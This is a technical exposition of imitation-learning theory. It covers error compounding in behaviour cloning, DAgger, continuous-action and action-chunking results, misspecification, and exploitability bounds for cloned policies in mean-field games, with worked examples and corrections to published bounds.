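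The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. Fitting each new policy to all the data so far is a *no-regret* method for suitable loss functions. This means that the copies' average error, each measured in the states it reached itself, gets close to the error ε* of the best single policy on the pooled states from all rounds. At least one copy must therefore have an error of about ε* or less in its own states. Together with the recovery theorem, this gives

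$$C(\pi^A) \le C(\pi^E) + u\,H\,\varepsilon^{*} + \text{a constant}$$

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. Tasks in which u, the cost of one wrong action, stays small are *recoverable*.

When the expert could leave the ditch in a single step, the cloned policy lost 10.5 over 50 steps. With DAgger, the policy drives into the ditch during training and the expert shows it the way out. If it then errs 1% of the time both on the road and in the ditch, it loses 0.49, close to the bound of uHε* = 0.5. If the ditch has no exit, the bound is quadratic in H again. The bound is also weak if no available policy can match the expert both on the road and in the ditch, since ε* is then large.

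Foster and colleagues compare DAgger with log-loss cloning in terms of N. If the policy shares its parameters across steps, the bound for DAgger is of order uH·log(K)/N, which is no better than the R·log(K)/N bound for cloning unless u is small. If each step has a separate policy, the bound for DAgger is of order u·log(K)/N, which is 50 times smaller than the bound for cloning when u = 1 and R = 50.

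These comparisons assume that the expert's answers are worth copying. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who takes a random action with probability η at each step, and a learner who wants to match what the expert would achieve without this noise. If η is larger than about 1/H, a learner with recordings alone may need exponentially many runs in H, even if it knows η and the distribution of the noise. For example, suppose a driver can reach the last stretch of a road only by making no wrong turn. With η = 0.2 and 50 steps, about one recorded run in 70,000 gets there. A learner that drives itself and queries the expert gets there as soon as it has learned the earlier turns. Sriraman and colleagues prove that such a learner needs at most on the order of H²·log K rounds, for a fixed accuracy and noise level. In this setting, asking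 the expert helps even if the policy shares its parameters across steps.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle is a real number, so a copy will almost never match the expert's exactly. The probability that their actions differ is then 1, however good the copy is, and the bounds above guarantee nothing. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures the distance between the two actions. With continuous actions, the loss can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in tasks where mistakes seem to have little effect.

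Their condition for a forgiving task is a strong form of *stability*. Run the same system twice, with states sₙ and sₙ′ and actions aₙ and aₙ′. The system is stable if there are constants c ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that always

$$\|s_n - s_n'\| \le c\,\lambda^{n}\,\|s_0 - s_0'\| + c\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\lambda^{\,n-1-k}\,\|a_k - a_k'\|.$$

The effect of any disturbance therefore dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues assume this both for the environment on its own (open-loop stability) and for the environment under the expert's control (closed-loop stability). They consider copies that are smooth functions of the current state, possibly with added noise that does not depend on the state. For some tasks that meet these conditions, any such copy has a loss at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a cap that depends on the copy's smoothness. The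 factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses a pair of environments that the recordings cannot tell apart. Let the state have coordinates x and y, and let the action add b to the next x. One version of the construction has

- environment 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + b, next y = −0.75x;
- environment 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + b, next y = 0.

The action can also change y, but this does not matter here. Both environments return to zero if left alone. In the recordings x is always 0, and in both environments the expert chooses b = −0.75y. A smooth copy learns approximately b = −0.75y + kx, but the recordings do not determine k. The copy's −0.75y term cancels the 0.75y in the update of x, so the next x is (1.5 + k)x in environment 1 and (−0.875 + k)x in environment 2. These factors differ by 2.375, so for any k at least one of them has a size of 1.1875 or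 more. In that environment, any error in x grows by about 19% or more per step, which is at least about 5,400-fold in 50 steps. Environment 1 was stable only because of the link from y to x, and the copied action removes that link. In the full construction, the learner also has to estimate a curved function at the first step, and its small error there moves x away from 0.

The proof leaves several ways to avoid exponential growth. If the copy itself keeps the environment stable, the loss is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, with no factor of H. A learner that knows the transitions can restrict itself to such copies. Recordings that vary enough in every direction, including x, also rule out exponential growth. In this construction, a copy that is not a smooth function of the current state can avoid it too. Suppose the next x is either rx + b or −rx + b, and the learner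 does not know which. A policy that alternates between b = −rx and b = rx brings x to zero within two steps in either case.

*Action chunking*, which is common in robotics, is a more practical way to keep errors from compounding. The policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the environment is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. The proof also requires the chunks to come from a policy that is stable in some simulated model of the environment, but this model need not be accurate.

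Suppose, for example, that the next x is 0.9x + b, but the copy has learned a correction for −0.9x + b, so it chooses b = 0.9x. If it observes x at every step, x grows by a factor of 1.8 each time. If it plans a chunk of seven actions, the first action would bring x to zero under the dynamics it has learned, so it sets the other six to zero. In the real environment, the first action still multiplies x by 1.8, but x then shrinks by 10% per step. After seven steps x is 0.96 times its original size, so errors no longer grow from one chunk to the next. This works only if the copy carries out the whole chunk before observing x again. If it predicted seven actions but observed x again after the first, x would still grow by a factor of 1.8 at each step.

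Chunking cannot help if the environment is unstable on its own. Simchowitz and colleagues show that in that case, with clean recordings alone, errors can grow like 2^H for any learner and any kind of policy, even if the expert keeps the system stable. The recordings have to change, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, but record the action the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert corrects small deviations, which was also the purpose of Pomerleau's shifted camera images. If half the runs are noisy and half clean, and the dynamics and policies are smooth, the squared error over a run is at most of order H times the squared error on the recordings. This takes one round of data collection, with no further questions to the expert. The clean runs matter because noise shifts the average path, and training on noisy runs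 alone can leave an error that more data does not remove.

Another common practice is to round each continuous action to one of a finite set of values, which makes the log loss usable again. The rounding adds its own errors, which can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) shows that the loss due to rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and a small change of state changes the probabilities of the rounded actions only slightly. Errors can still compound exponentially if the action merely varies continuously with the state.

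### An expert outside the policy class

The result of Foster and colleagues assumes that one of the candidates is the expert's policy. When none of them is, the problem is called *misspecification*. For example, a small language model trained on the output of a larger one may not be able to reproduce it exactly, however much data it has. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) find that with the log loss, the learned policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert's runs can exceed the best candidate's by a factor that grows in proportion to H, even with unlimited data.

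To see why, suppose that runs last 100 steps, the expert is deterministic, and the learner must choose between two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except in one run in 1,000, where it gives the expert's action a probability of only 0.1 at every step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.998 at every step of every run. The average log loss per run is 0.23 for A and 0.20 for B, so with enough data the learner chooses B. But B departs from the expert at least once in 18% of runs, and A in only 0.1%. A has the higher loss because log loss adds up over steps, so a failed run is penalised at all 100 steps, even though it is only one run in 1,000. If A gave the expert's action a probability of zero in that run, its log loss would be infinite, and the learner would choose any policy with a finite loss instead.

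Rohatgi and colleagues show that no method that trains on a sum of per-step losses can avoid this factor of H in general. Their lower bound also covers some methods that query the expert, including forward training, a forerunner of DAgger that trains one policy for each step in turn. The recordings contain enough information to do better. An estimator that compares candidates by the probabilities they give to whole runs keeps the ratio constant, but it requires a difficult optimisation over pairs of candidates and is impractical for large classes. For a simple class of sequence models, they prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring the ratio close to constant. With only two tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce it from H to H/k for any fixed k.

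The table lists the main results, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in N and H. In the rows on continuous actions, "error" means error on the recorded data.

| Assumption | Rate | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate action for each state and step | Loss SH²/N | Recorded runs; queries do not help in the worst case |
| The same, with known transitions and a deterministic expert | Loss SH^(3/2)/N | Recorded runs and the transition probabilities |
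| Deterministic expert among K candidates, total reward at most R | Loss R·log K/N | Recorded runs |
| Random expert among K candidates, total reward at most R | Loss R√(log K/N) | Recorded runs and the log loss |
| One wrong action costs at most u if the expert takes over | Extra cost uHε* | An expert who answers questions for about uH rounds |
| Expert with noise above about 1/H per step | Runs exponential in H from recordings; H²·log K rounds with queries | Queries in the states the copy reaches |
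| Continuous actions, stable environment, smooth copy | Loss at least 1.05^H times the error in some tasks, up to a cap | A different kind of policy, more varied recordings or known transitions |
| Continuous actions, stable environment, chunked copy | Squared error over a run at most a constant times the squared error | Long enough chunks, carried out in full |
| Continuous actions, environment stable only under the expert | 2^H times the error in some tasks with clean recordings; H times the squared error with added noise | Clean and noisy runs, smooth dynamics and policies |
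| Expert outside the policy class | Squared distance up to H times that of the best candidate | An impractical estimator to avoid the factor H |

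## Proofs for a population whose behaviour changes the environment

The proofs for one copy assume that the copy and the expert face the same transition probabilities, so the transitions can shrink the gap between their state distributions but cannot widen it. That assumption fails when every car in a city runs the copy, because the copies produce different traffic from the experts, and the traffic changes where each car goes next. Ramponi and colleagues proved a bound for this case that grows exponentially with the horizon H, rather than with H².

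### The population and one agent within it

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) uses households to illustrate why a mean-field game treats the population as fixed for each player. A household deciding how much to consume takes wages and interest rates as given, although these depend on what all households do together. This is only an approximation when the number of households is finite. An equilibrium of the mean-field game is generally not an exact equilibrium for N players, but *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that it gets closer to one as N grows.

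The model of Ramponi and colleagues has finitely many states and actions, H steps and a starting distribution ρ₀. The reward r(s, a, ρ) and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, ρ) both depend on the population distribution ρ. If everyone uses policy π, the population distribution changes from one step to the next by

$$\rho_{n+1}^{\pi}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \rho_n^{\pi}(s)\,\pi_n(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\rho_n^{\pi}).$$

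The distribution appears twice on the right, once as the share of agents in each state and once as an influence on how they all move.

Now let one agent in this population use a different policy π′. The probabilities of where this agent is follow a similar rule:

$$\rho_{n+1}^{\pi,\pi'}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \rho_n^{\pi,\pi'}(s)\,\pi'_n(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\rho_n^{\pi}).$$

The first superscript is the population's policy and the second is the agent's. The transition probabilities still depend on ρ^π, because one agent is too small to change the traffic. If all the other cars stay on the road and this one drives into a ditch, the share of cars in the ditch is 0, although this car is there with probability 1. When the agent uses the same policy as everyone else, its distribution equals the population's. As before, ρ^E and ρ^A are the distributions of a population of experts and a population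 of copies. A single copy among experts has the distribution ρ^{E,A}.

Two constants limit how strongly the population matters. For every state, every action and any two distributions ρ and ρ′,

$$|r(s,a,\rho)-r(s,a,\rho')|\le L_r\|\rho-\rho'\|_1,\qquad \|P(\cdot\mid s,a,\rho)-P(\cdot\mid s,a,\rho')\|_1\le L_P\|\rho-\rho'\|_1,$$

where ‖·‖₁ stands for the L1 distance. L_r is the *reward coupling* and L_P the *population coupling*. Suppose a car gets through a junction in one step with probability 0.9 − 0.1x, where x is the share of all cars waiting there. If x rises by 0.1, the population distribution moves by an L1 distance of 0.2 and the transition probabilities move by 0.02, so L_P is 0.1. Neither constant has to be small, but both must be finite. A jam that forms the moment x passes 30% has no finite L_P. With finitely many states and actions, the two conditions also guarantee that the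 game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

Ramponi and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −r_max and r_max only when the population consists of experts. In a population of copies, rewards may fall outside this range, for example if the copies crowd together in a way that experts never do. The constant L_r limits how far outside the range they can fall.

### Why exploitability is the measure

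The exploitability of a policy π is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\rho^{\pi})-V(\pi,\rho^{\pi}).$$

The population distribution ρ^π stays the same whatever the deviator does. Ramponi and colleagues chose this measure over value loss because a whole population may adopt the learned policy, and no individual should then want to abandon it. As the example of the two roads into town showed, copies can do better than the experts on average without being in equilibrium. With a single car and an optimal expert, the two measures are equal, so the new bounds can be compared with the old ones.

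How to interpret the recordings also depends on whether they show an equilibrium or the best joint outcome. Ramponi and colleagues criticise a 2017 method by Jiachen Yang and colleagues that treats the whole population as a single decision-maker, with the population distribution as its state. This assumes that the experts cooperate to maximise their joint reward. If they each pursue their own reward, the method infers the wrong reward from their behaviour.

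### Splitting exploitability into four sums

The proof compares the deviator and the copy with the experts in small steps. It needs three gaps:

- dₙ = ‖ρₙ^A − ρₙ^E‖₁, the gap between a population of copies and a population of experts;
- Gₙ, the gap between the state-action probabilities of one copy among experts and those of an expert, as in the proof for one copy;
- fₙ(π) = ‖ρₙ^{A,π} − ρₙ^{E,π}‖₁, the gap between where an agent with policy π would be among copies and where it would be among experts.

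For any deviating policy π′, the gain V(π′, ρ^A) − V(π^A, ρ^A) is the sum of the four differences in this table. All sums run over the H steps.

| Difference | What changes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| V(π′, ρ^A) − V(π′, ρ^E) | The deviator is among copies instead of experts | L_r Σdₙ + r_max Σfₙ(π′) |
| V(π′, ρ^E) − V(π^E, ρ^E) | Among experts, the deviator's policy replaces the expert's | 0 |
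| V(π^E, ρ^E) − V(π^A, ρ^E) | Among experts, the copy's policy replaces the expert's | r_max ΣGₙ |
| V(π^A, ρ^E) − V(π^A, ρ^A) | The copy is among copies instead of experts | L_r Σdₙ + r_max Σfₙ(π^A) |

The bound of 0 holds because the experts are in equilibrium, so none of them gains by deviating. This is the only step in the proof that uses the equilibrium. The term r_max ΣGₙ bounds the loss that one copy incurs among experts.

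When an agent keeps its policy but the population changes, the agent's reward can change for two reasons. The same state and action may now give a different reward, with a difference of at most L_r·dₙ at step n. The agent may also be in different states because the population affects its transitions, which lowers its reward by at most r_max·fₙ. We only need to know r_max for a population of experts, since the first term already covers the change in rewards.

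Adding the four limits gives

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le 2L_r\sum_n d_n+r_{\max}\Big(\sum_n G_n+\max_{\pi'}\sum_n f_n(\pi')+\sum_n f_n(\pi^A)\Big).$$

Ramponi and colleagues incorrectly state the result for the absolute value of the gain. If the copy is perfect, all four sums are zero, but a deviator with a bad policy still has a negative gain, whose absolute value is greater than zero. The error does not affect the bound on exploitability, which requires only an upper limit on the gain. Lambrecht and Laurière state their version without the absolute value.

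### When only the rewards depend on the population

If L_P = 0, traffic has no effect on how a car moves, so fₙ(π) is zero for every policy. The population of copies is then spread over the states just as a lone copy would be, and the proof for one copy gives dₙ ≤ nε and Gₙ ≤ (n+1)ε. Therefore

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le \varepsilon\left[r_{\max}\frac{H(H+1)}{2}+L_rH(H-1)\right]\le H^2(r_{\max}+2L_r)\,\varepsilon.$$

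The last expression is Theorem 1 of Ramponi and colleagues. For long horizons, it is about twice the middle expression because it rounds both sums up to H². Crowding that affects only rewards therefore increases the constant but doesn't change the growth with H.

The two roads into town are a game of this kind with H = 2. Each driver picks a road at step 0 and receives a reward at step 1 equal to minus the travel time. We measure rewards relative to the 20 minutes that both roads take among the experts, so r_max is 0. The copies that take the narrow road 60% of the time have ε = 0.2. They add 2 minutes to the narrow road and move the population distribution by 0.2, so L_r = 10. The true exploitability is 1.2 minutes, while Theorem 1 gives an upper bound of 16 minutes and the middle expression gives one of 4 minutes.

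### When the transitions depend on the population

With L_P above 0, the copies' errors change the traffic, and the changed traffic moves the copies further from where experts would be. To see how fast the gap dₙ can grow, write Pₙ^A and Pₙ^E for the transition probabilities in the copies' and the experts' traffic at step n. The difference between the two populations at the next step is the sum over states and actions of

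$$\rho_n^A\pi_n^AP_n^A-\rho_n^E\pi_n^EP_n^E=(\rho_n^A-\rho_n^E)\,\pi_n^AP_n^A+\rho_n^E(\pi_n^A-\pi_n^E)\,P_n^A+\rho_n^E\pi_n^E(P_n^A-P_n^E).$$

Take absolute values and sum over the next states too. The term with ρₙ^A − ρₙ^E contributes at most dₙ, because probabilities add up to 1. The term with the difference between policies contributes at most ε, because it weights that difference by the experts' distribution, as the cloning error does. The term with the difference between transition probabilities is the new one, and it contributes at most L_P·dₙ. So

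$$d_{n+1}\le(1+L_P)\,d_n+\varepsilon.$$

The limit on the gap grows like a savings account that earns interest at the rate L_P and receives a deposit of ε at every step. Both populations start from the same distribution, so d₀ = 0 and

$$d_n\le\varepsilon\left[1+(1+L_P)+\dots+(1+L_P)^{n-1}\right]=\varepsilon\,\frac{(1+L_P)^n-1}{L_P}.$$

The same steps work for an agent that keeps its policy π while the population changes. Its policy is the same in both populations, so ε drops out and fₙ₊₁(π) ≤ fₙ(π) + L_P·dₙ. Adding up the interest without the deposits gives

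$$f_n(\pi)\le\varepsilon\left[\frac{(1+L_P)^n-1}{L_P}-n\right],$$

whatever π is. The deviator can therefore choose any policy without weakening the bound. The remaining gap, Gₙ, concerns one copy among experts. The traffic there is the experts' traffic, so Gₙ is at most (n+1)ε, as before.

Ramponi and colleagues simplify these sums by dropping the negative terms. They limit Σdₙ and both sums of fₙ by ε(1 + L_P)^H/L_P², and ΣGₙ by H²ε. The result is their Theorem 3:

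$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le 2\varepsilon\,(L_r+r_{\max})\,\frac{(1+L_P)^H}{L_P^2}+\varepsilon H^2r_{\max}.$$

This is only an upper limit. Ramponi and colleagues do not claim that it is tight, and they know of no matching lower bound.

### Weak coupling

Theorem 3 has an odd feature. As L_P approaches 0, the game approaches one in which Theorem 1 applies, but the bound in Theorem 3 goes to infinity because it divides by L_P². The terms that Ramponi and colleagues dropped are the cause. Keeping them gives

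$$\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}d_n\le\varepsilon B,\qquad B=\frac{(1+L_P)^H-1}{L_P^2}-\frac{H}{L_P}.$$

To find the limit, expand the power: (1 + L_P)^H = 1 + H·L_P + ½H(H−1)·L_P² + … The 1 cancels, H·L_P divided by L_P² cancels against H/L_P, and what remains is

$$B=\frac{H(H-1)}{2}+\frac{H(H-1)(H-2)}{6}\,L_P+\dots$$

So εB tends to εH(H−1)/2, which is the sum of nε over the steps. The table shows how far apart the two versions are for a horizon of 50.

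| Population coupling L_P | Published factor (1 + L_P)^H/L_P² | Exact factor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,051,245 | 1,245 |
| 0.01 | 16,446 | 1,446 |
| 0.05 | 4,587 | 3,187 |
| 0.1 | 11,739 | 11,139 |

The published factor is smallest when L_P is about 0.04 and grows as the coupling gets weaker than that. A game that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L_P = 0.001 also satisfies it with L_P = 0.04, so anyone using Theorem 3 as it stands can insert the larger value and avoid part of this problem. The exact factor is still always better.

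The sums of fₙ shrink to zero as the coupling vanishes, since their exact limit is ε[B − H(H−1)/2]. With all the terms kept, the bound on exploitability becomes

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le\varepsilon\left[2(L_r+r_{\max})\,B-r_{\max}\frac{H(H-3)}{2}\right].$$

As L_P → 0, this becomes exactly the sharper form of Theorem 1, so adding a little population coupling to a game causes no sudden change. The effect of coupling depends on the product of L_P and H. For long horizons, B is about 0.72H² if L_P = 1/H and about 5.7H² if L_P = 5/H, compared with 0.5H² without coupling. Exponential growth therefore becomes noticeable only once the horizon is longer than about 1/L_P steps.

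### An example with fifty steps

If L_P = 0.1, as at the junction, and the cloning error is ε = 0.02, the gap between the two populations is at most 0.2(1.1ⁿ − 1), compared with 0.02n without coupling. For a deterministic expert, this cloning error means that the copy chooses the right action 99% of the time.

| Step n | Limit on dₙ without coupling | Limit on dₙ with L_P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
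| 20 | 0.4 | 1.15 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 1.97 |
| 26 | 0.52 | 2.18 |
| 50 | 1 | 23.3 |

An L1 distance can never exceed 2, so the limit carries no information from step 26 onwards. The populations may still be close by then, but the proof can no longer rule out that they are far apart. Without coupling, the limit is only 1 at step 50, so the two populations must still overlap by at least half.

The same numbers give limits on three quantities: the loss of one copy among experts, the loss of everyone when all are copies, and the gain a deviator could make when all are copies. Let r_max = 1 and L_r = 0. Rewards then lie between −1 and 1, so no loss or gain over 50 steps can exceed 100. When all are copies, the two lower rows of the table of differences limit everyone's loss to ε[(L_r + r_max)B + r_max·H].

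| Limit over 50 steps, ε = 0.02 | L_P = 0 | L_P = 0.01 | L_P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one copy among experts | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Loss of everyone when all are copies | 25.5 | 29.9 | 224 |
| Exploitability, all terms kept | 25.5 | 34.4 | 422 |
| Exploitability, as published | 50 | 708 | 520 |

With a coupling of 0.1, only the limit for one copy among experts is below 100. With a coupling of 0.01, all three limits are useful, but the published form of the theorem gives 708, which would lead a reader to think that cloning has no guarantee.

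Reducing the cloning error ε lowers the exploitability, but ε must be very small to keep the exploitability low over long horizons. To keep it below 1% of its maximum over 50 steps, ε must be below about 1/1,275 without coupling and about 1/21,000 with a coupling of 0.1. Doubling the horizon to 100 steps roughly halves the allowed error without coupling, but divides it by 65 with coupling, to about 1/1,400,000.

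### Environments that forget the past

The factor 1 + L_P allows for the worst case, in which every difference between the populations carries over in full to the next step. In the game with the ditch, the 1 is accurate if cars never get out. If cars get back on the road by themselves, part of the difference disappears at each step.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, use a finer constant. Let K_s be the largest L1 distance between the next-state probabilities from two different states, for the same action and population. Let K_a be the same for two different actions in one state. If everyone's policy stays the same, a difference between two populations grows by a factor of at most

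$$\frac{K_s}{2}+\frac{K_a}{2}+L_P$$

per step. Putting this factor in place of 1 + L_P in the recursion for dₙ changes the outcome completely when it is below 1. Suppose K_s = K_a = 0.8 and again L_P = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. The factor is 0.9, so dₙ₊₁ ≤ 0.9dₙ + 0.02, and the gap never exceeds 0.2 however long the run is. The same reasoning keeps each fₙ below 0.1 and each Gₙ below 0.12. With r_max = 1 and L_r = 0, the exploitability over 50 steps is then at most 16 instead of 422, and the limit grows in proportion to H.

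K_s and K_a can each be as large as 2, so the finer constant may also exceed 1 + L_P, and then the original factor is better. But if the next state depends only weakly on the current one, this can offset some population coupling, just as the loss of a single copy stays linear in H on a road where mistakes correct themselves.

Yardim and colleagues studied a different source of error. When N players follow a mean-field equilibrium, chance alone makes the actual shares differ from the predicted ones by about 1/√N, and this difference can grow from step to step as dₙ does. They proved that it grows exponentially in some games, where the number of players must be of order 2^H before the mean-field equilibrium is a good approximation. Exponential growth cannot happen if L_P = 0. Their result makes exponential growth more plausible for cloning too, but does not prove it, because their players follow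 the equilibrium policy without any copying error.

### Shocks that hit everyone at once

So far, the population distribution at each step has been predictable because the randomness of individual agents averages out. Lambrecht and Laurière add *common noise*, random shocks that hit all agents together. For example, a politician's remark can influence every trader in a market, and a calm day cuts the output of every wind farm in a region. The transition probabilities depend on the shock at each step, so the population distribution becomes random.

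Agents can then do better by observing the population distribution. For example, a driver who knows only their own position cannot tell whether a storm has just emptied the motorway. A policy in this model therefore has the form πₙ(a | s, ρ), where s is the agent's own state and ρ is the current population distribution. The cloning error ε is again the L1 distance between the copy's and the expert's action probabilities, now also averaged over the shocks. It is measured only at population distributions that experts produce.

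A further constant, L_E, limits how much policies change with the population distribution. If that distribution changes by some L1 distance, the action probabilities change on average by at most L_E times that distance. Suppose that when another 10% of all cars are on the motorway, each driver is 10 percentage points more likely to leave it. The population distribution and the action probabilities then both change by 0.2, so L_E is 1.

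The recursion gains one term. Under the same shocks, copies see a different crowd from the one that experts would have seen, and they react to it. This adds at most L_E·dₙ to the gap at the next step. In expectation over the shocks,

$$\mathbb{E}[d_{n+1}]\le(1+L_P+L_E)\,\mathbb{E}[d_n]+\varepsilon,$$

and the bound on exploitability becomes

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)\le\varepsilon\left[2\big(L_r+r_{\max}+L_Er_{\max}\big)\,\frac{(1+L)^H}{L^2}+H^2r_{\max}\right],$$

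where L = L_P + L_E. With L_E = 0 this is Theorem 3 of Ramponi and colleagues, including its needless divergence when the constants are small.

The new constant, L_E, can matter more than the old one, L_P. With L_P = 0.1, L_E = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit on the expected gap passes 2 at step 7 instead of step 26. It still passes 2 at step 7 if L_P is 0, which means the population has no effect on the environment, but the agents still influence each other by reacting to what they see.

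A copy that ignores the crowd cannot match an expert who reacts to it, though such a copy may seem safer because its own reaction to the crowd is zero. If an expert leaves the motorway with probability 0.3 in light traffic and 0.7 in heavy traffic, and both are equally common, any copy that ignores traffic has a cloning error of at least 0.4, however much data it is trained on. In the experiments of Lambrecht and Laurière, copies that observed the population imitated the experts better than those that did not.

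Unlike the earlier theorem, Lambrecht and Laurière's also requires both the deviator and the copy to use policies that satisfy the condition with the constant L_E. An individual who reacts to the crowd more sharply than L_E allows might gain more than the bound. Without common noise, this restriction would not limit the deviator's gain, because the crowd at each step would be predictable and the deviator would not need to observe it.

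For one copy among experts, common noise changes very little. Lambrecht and Laurière prove that

$$\left|V(\pi^E,\rho^E)-V(\pi^A,\rho^E)\right|\le H^2\,r_{\max}\,\varepsilon.$$

For any given sequence of shocks, the experts' traffic is the same whether the agent is an expert or a copy. The proof for a lone car therefore applies to each sequence, and averaging over the shocks gives the result. As before, the exact sum has H(H+1)/2 in place of H². The proof does not use the constants L_P, L_r and L_E, so they need not be finite. For example, if a jam forms the moment 30% of cars reach a junction, the theorem on exploitability no longer applies, but the bound on the loss of one copy among experts is unchanged.

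## Small games that test the population bound by calculation

Even when an upper bound grows exponentially, the quantity it bounds may not. To see whether cloning can cause exponential growth, Ramponi and colleagues calculated what happens in a game with two states. The loss that a population of copies suffers grows exponentially in this game, but exploitability stays small. In a slightly different game, exploitability grows exponentially too.

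### The attractor game

The *attractor game* of Ramponi and colleagues extends the example of the ditch with no exit, where each step in the ditch costs 1. In this game, even correct steering puts the car in the ditch with probability min{1, L·xₙ}, where xₙ is the share of all cars in the ditch at step n, as if wrecks scattered debris on the road. When L = 0, the game is the same as the ditch example.

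As in the example of the junction, the constant L is the population coupling L_P.

Experts always steer correctly. There are no wrecks among them, so correct steering never fails and every expert earns 0, the most that the game offers. Their policy is therefore an equilibrium and also the best joint outcome. A copy steers wrong with probability α at each step, which gives a cloning error of ε = 2α. It stays on the road for another step only if it steers correctly and also escapes the debris. When everyone is a copy, the share of cars in the ditch therefore follows

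$$1-x_{n+1}=(1-x_n)(1-\alpha)\left(1-\min\{1,Lx_n\}\right),\qquad x_0=0.$$

Ramponi and colleagues ran this recursion for many values of α, with L between 0.01 and 0.5 and horizons H from 3 to 100. For each L and H, they divided what they took to be the exploitability by ε and plotted the largest ratio on a logarithmic scale. They report that for cloning the ratio grows exponentially with the horizon as L increases, and they regard this as empirical support for Theorem 3, their exponential upper bound on exploitability.

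### Value loss in place of exploitability

The paper plots the sum of xₙ over the run, which is the value loss when all drivers are copies, because the experts lose nothing. The exploitability is this sum minus what the best deviator would lose among the same copies. The paper sets the deviator's loss to zero, which is right only if L = 0. For any larger L, a driver who never steers wrong can still hit debris from other cars' wrecks.

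The corrected figures below are a new calculation from the paper's own equations and do not appear in the paper. The best deviator always steers correctly. Its chance of still being on the road at step n is

$$p_n=\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\min\{1,Lx_k\}\right).$$

A copy faces the same debris and must also avoid n steering errors of its own, so its chance is (1 − α)ⁿpₙ. The deviator's gain at step n is the difference between the two chances, and the exploitability is

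$$\mathcal{E}(\pi^A)=\sum_{n=0}^{H-1}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^n\right]p_n.$$

The table follows the game for α = 0.01 and L = 0.5.

| Step n | Chance that a copy is in the ditch, xₙ | Chance that the best deviator is in the ditch, 1 − pₙ | Deviator's gain at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0248 | 0.0050 | 0.0198 |
| 3 | 0.0465 | 0.0173 | 0.0292 |
| 4 | 0.0780 | 0.0402 | 0.0378 |
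| 5 | 0.1228 | 0.0776 | 0.0452 |
| 10 | 0.6228 | 0.5829 | 0.0399 |
| 15 | 0.9742 | 0.9700 | 0.0042 |
| 20 | 0.9992 | 0.9990 | 0.0002 |

At step 1 there are no wrecks, so only the copies' own mistakes matter. By step 10 debris has put most cars in the ditch, and perfect steering helps very little. Over 50 steps a copy loses 40.6 and the best deviator loses 40.1. The exploitability is 0.47, less than one eightieth of the figure the paper's formula gives.

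The next table shows how the coupling affects each of the three quantities, again for α = 0.01 and 50 steps.

| Coupling L | Loss of one copy among experts | Loss of everyone when all are copies | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 40.6 | 0.47 |

Stronger coupling makes a population of copies much worse off, but it also reduces how much a deviator can gain. A single copy among experts loses the same amount however strong the coupling is, because experts leave no debris.

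In this game the exploitability can never grow exponentially. The chance pₙ is at most 1, and 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ is at most nα, so the exploitability is at most αH(H − 1)/2 for every L. Divided by ε = 2α, this gives H(H − 1)/4, and the ratio gets as close to that limit as we like when α is small. A corrected chart would therefore show the same curve for every L. For L = 0.1 and the paper's five horizons, the largest possible ratios are these:

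| Horizon H | Value loss of all copies, divided by ε | Exploitability, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 367 | 150 |
| 50 | 5,570 | 613 |
| 75 | 63,200 | 1,388 |
| 100 | 688,000 | 2,475 |

The correction also applies to the paper's curves for two errors based on occupancies, because those curves have the same value loss in the numerator.

### What grows exponentially in the attractor game

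The calculation by Ramponi and colleagues is still informative about the loss of everyone when all are copies. While xₙ is small, the recursion is close to

$$x_{n+1}\approx(1+L)\,x_n+\alpha.$$

This is the savings-account recursion from the proof, with an approximate equality instead of an inequality. Its solution is xₙ ≈ α[(1 + L)ⁿ − 1]/L. The L1 gap between copies and experts is 2xₙ, which matches the proof's upper bound, so improving that bound would require further assumptions. Summing over the steps gives a value loss of about αB, where B = [(1 + L)^H − 1]/L² − H/L is the exact factor from the proof.

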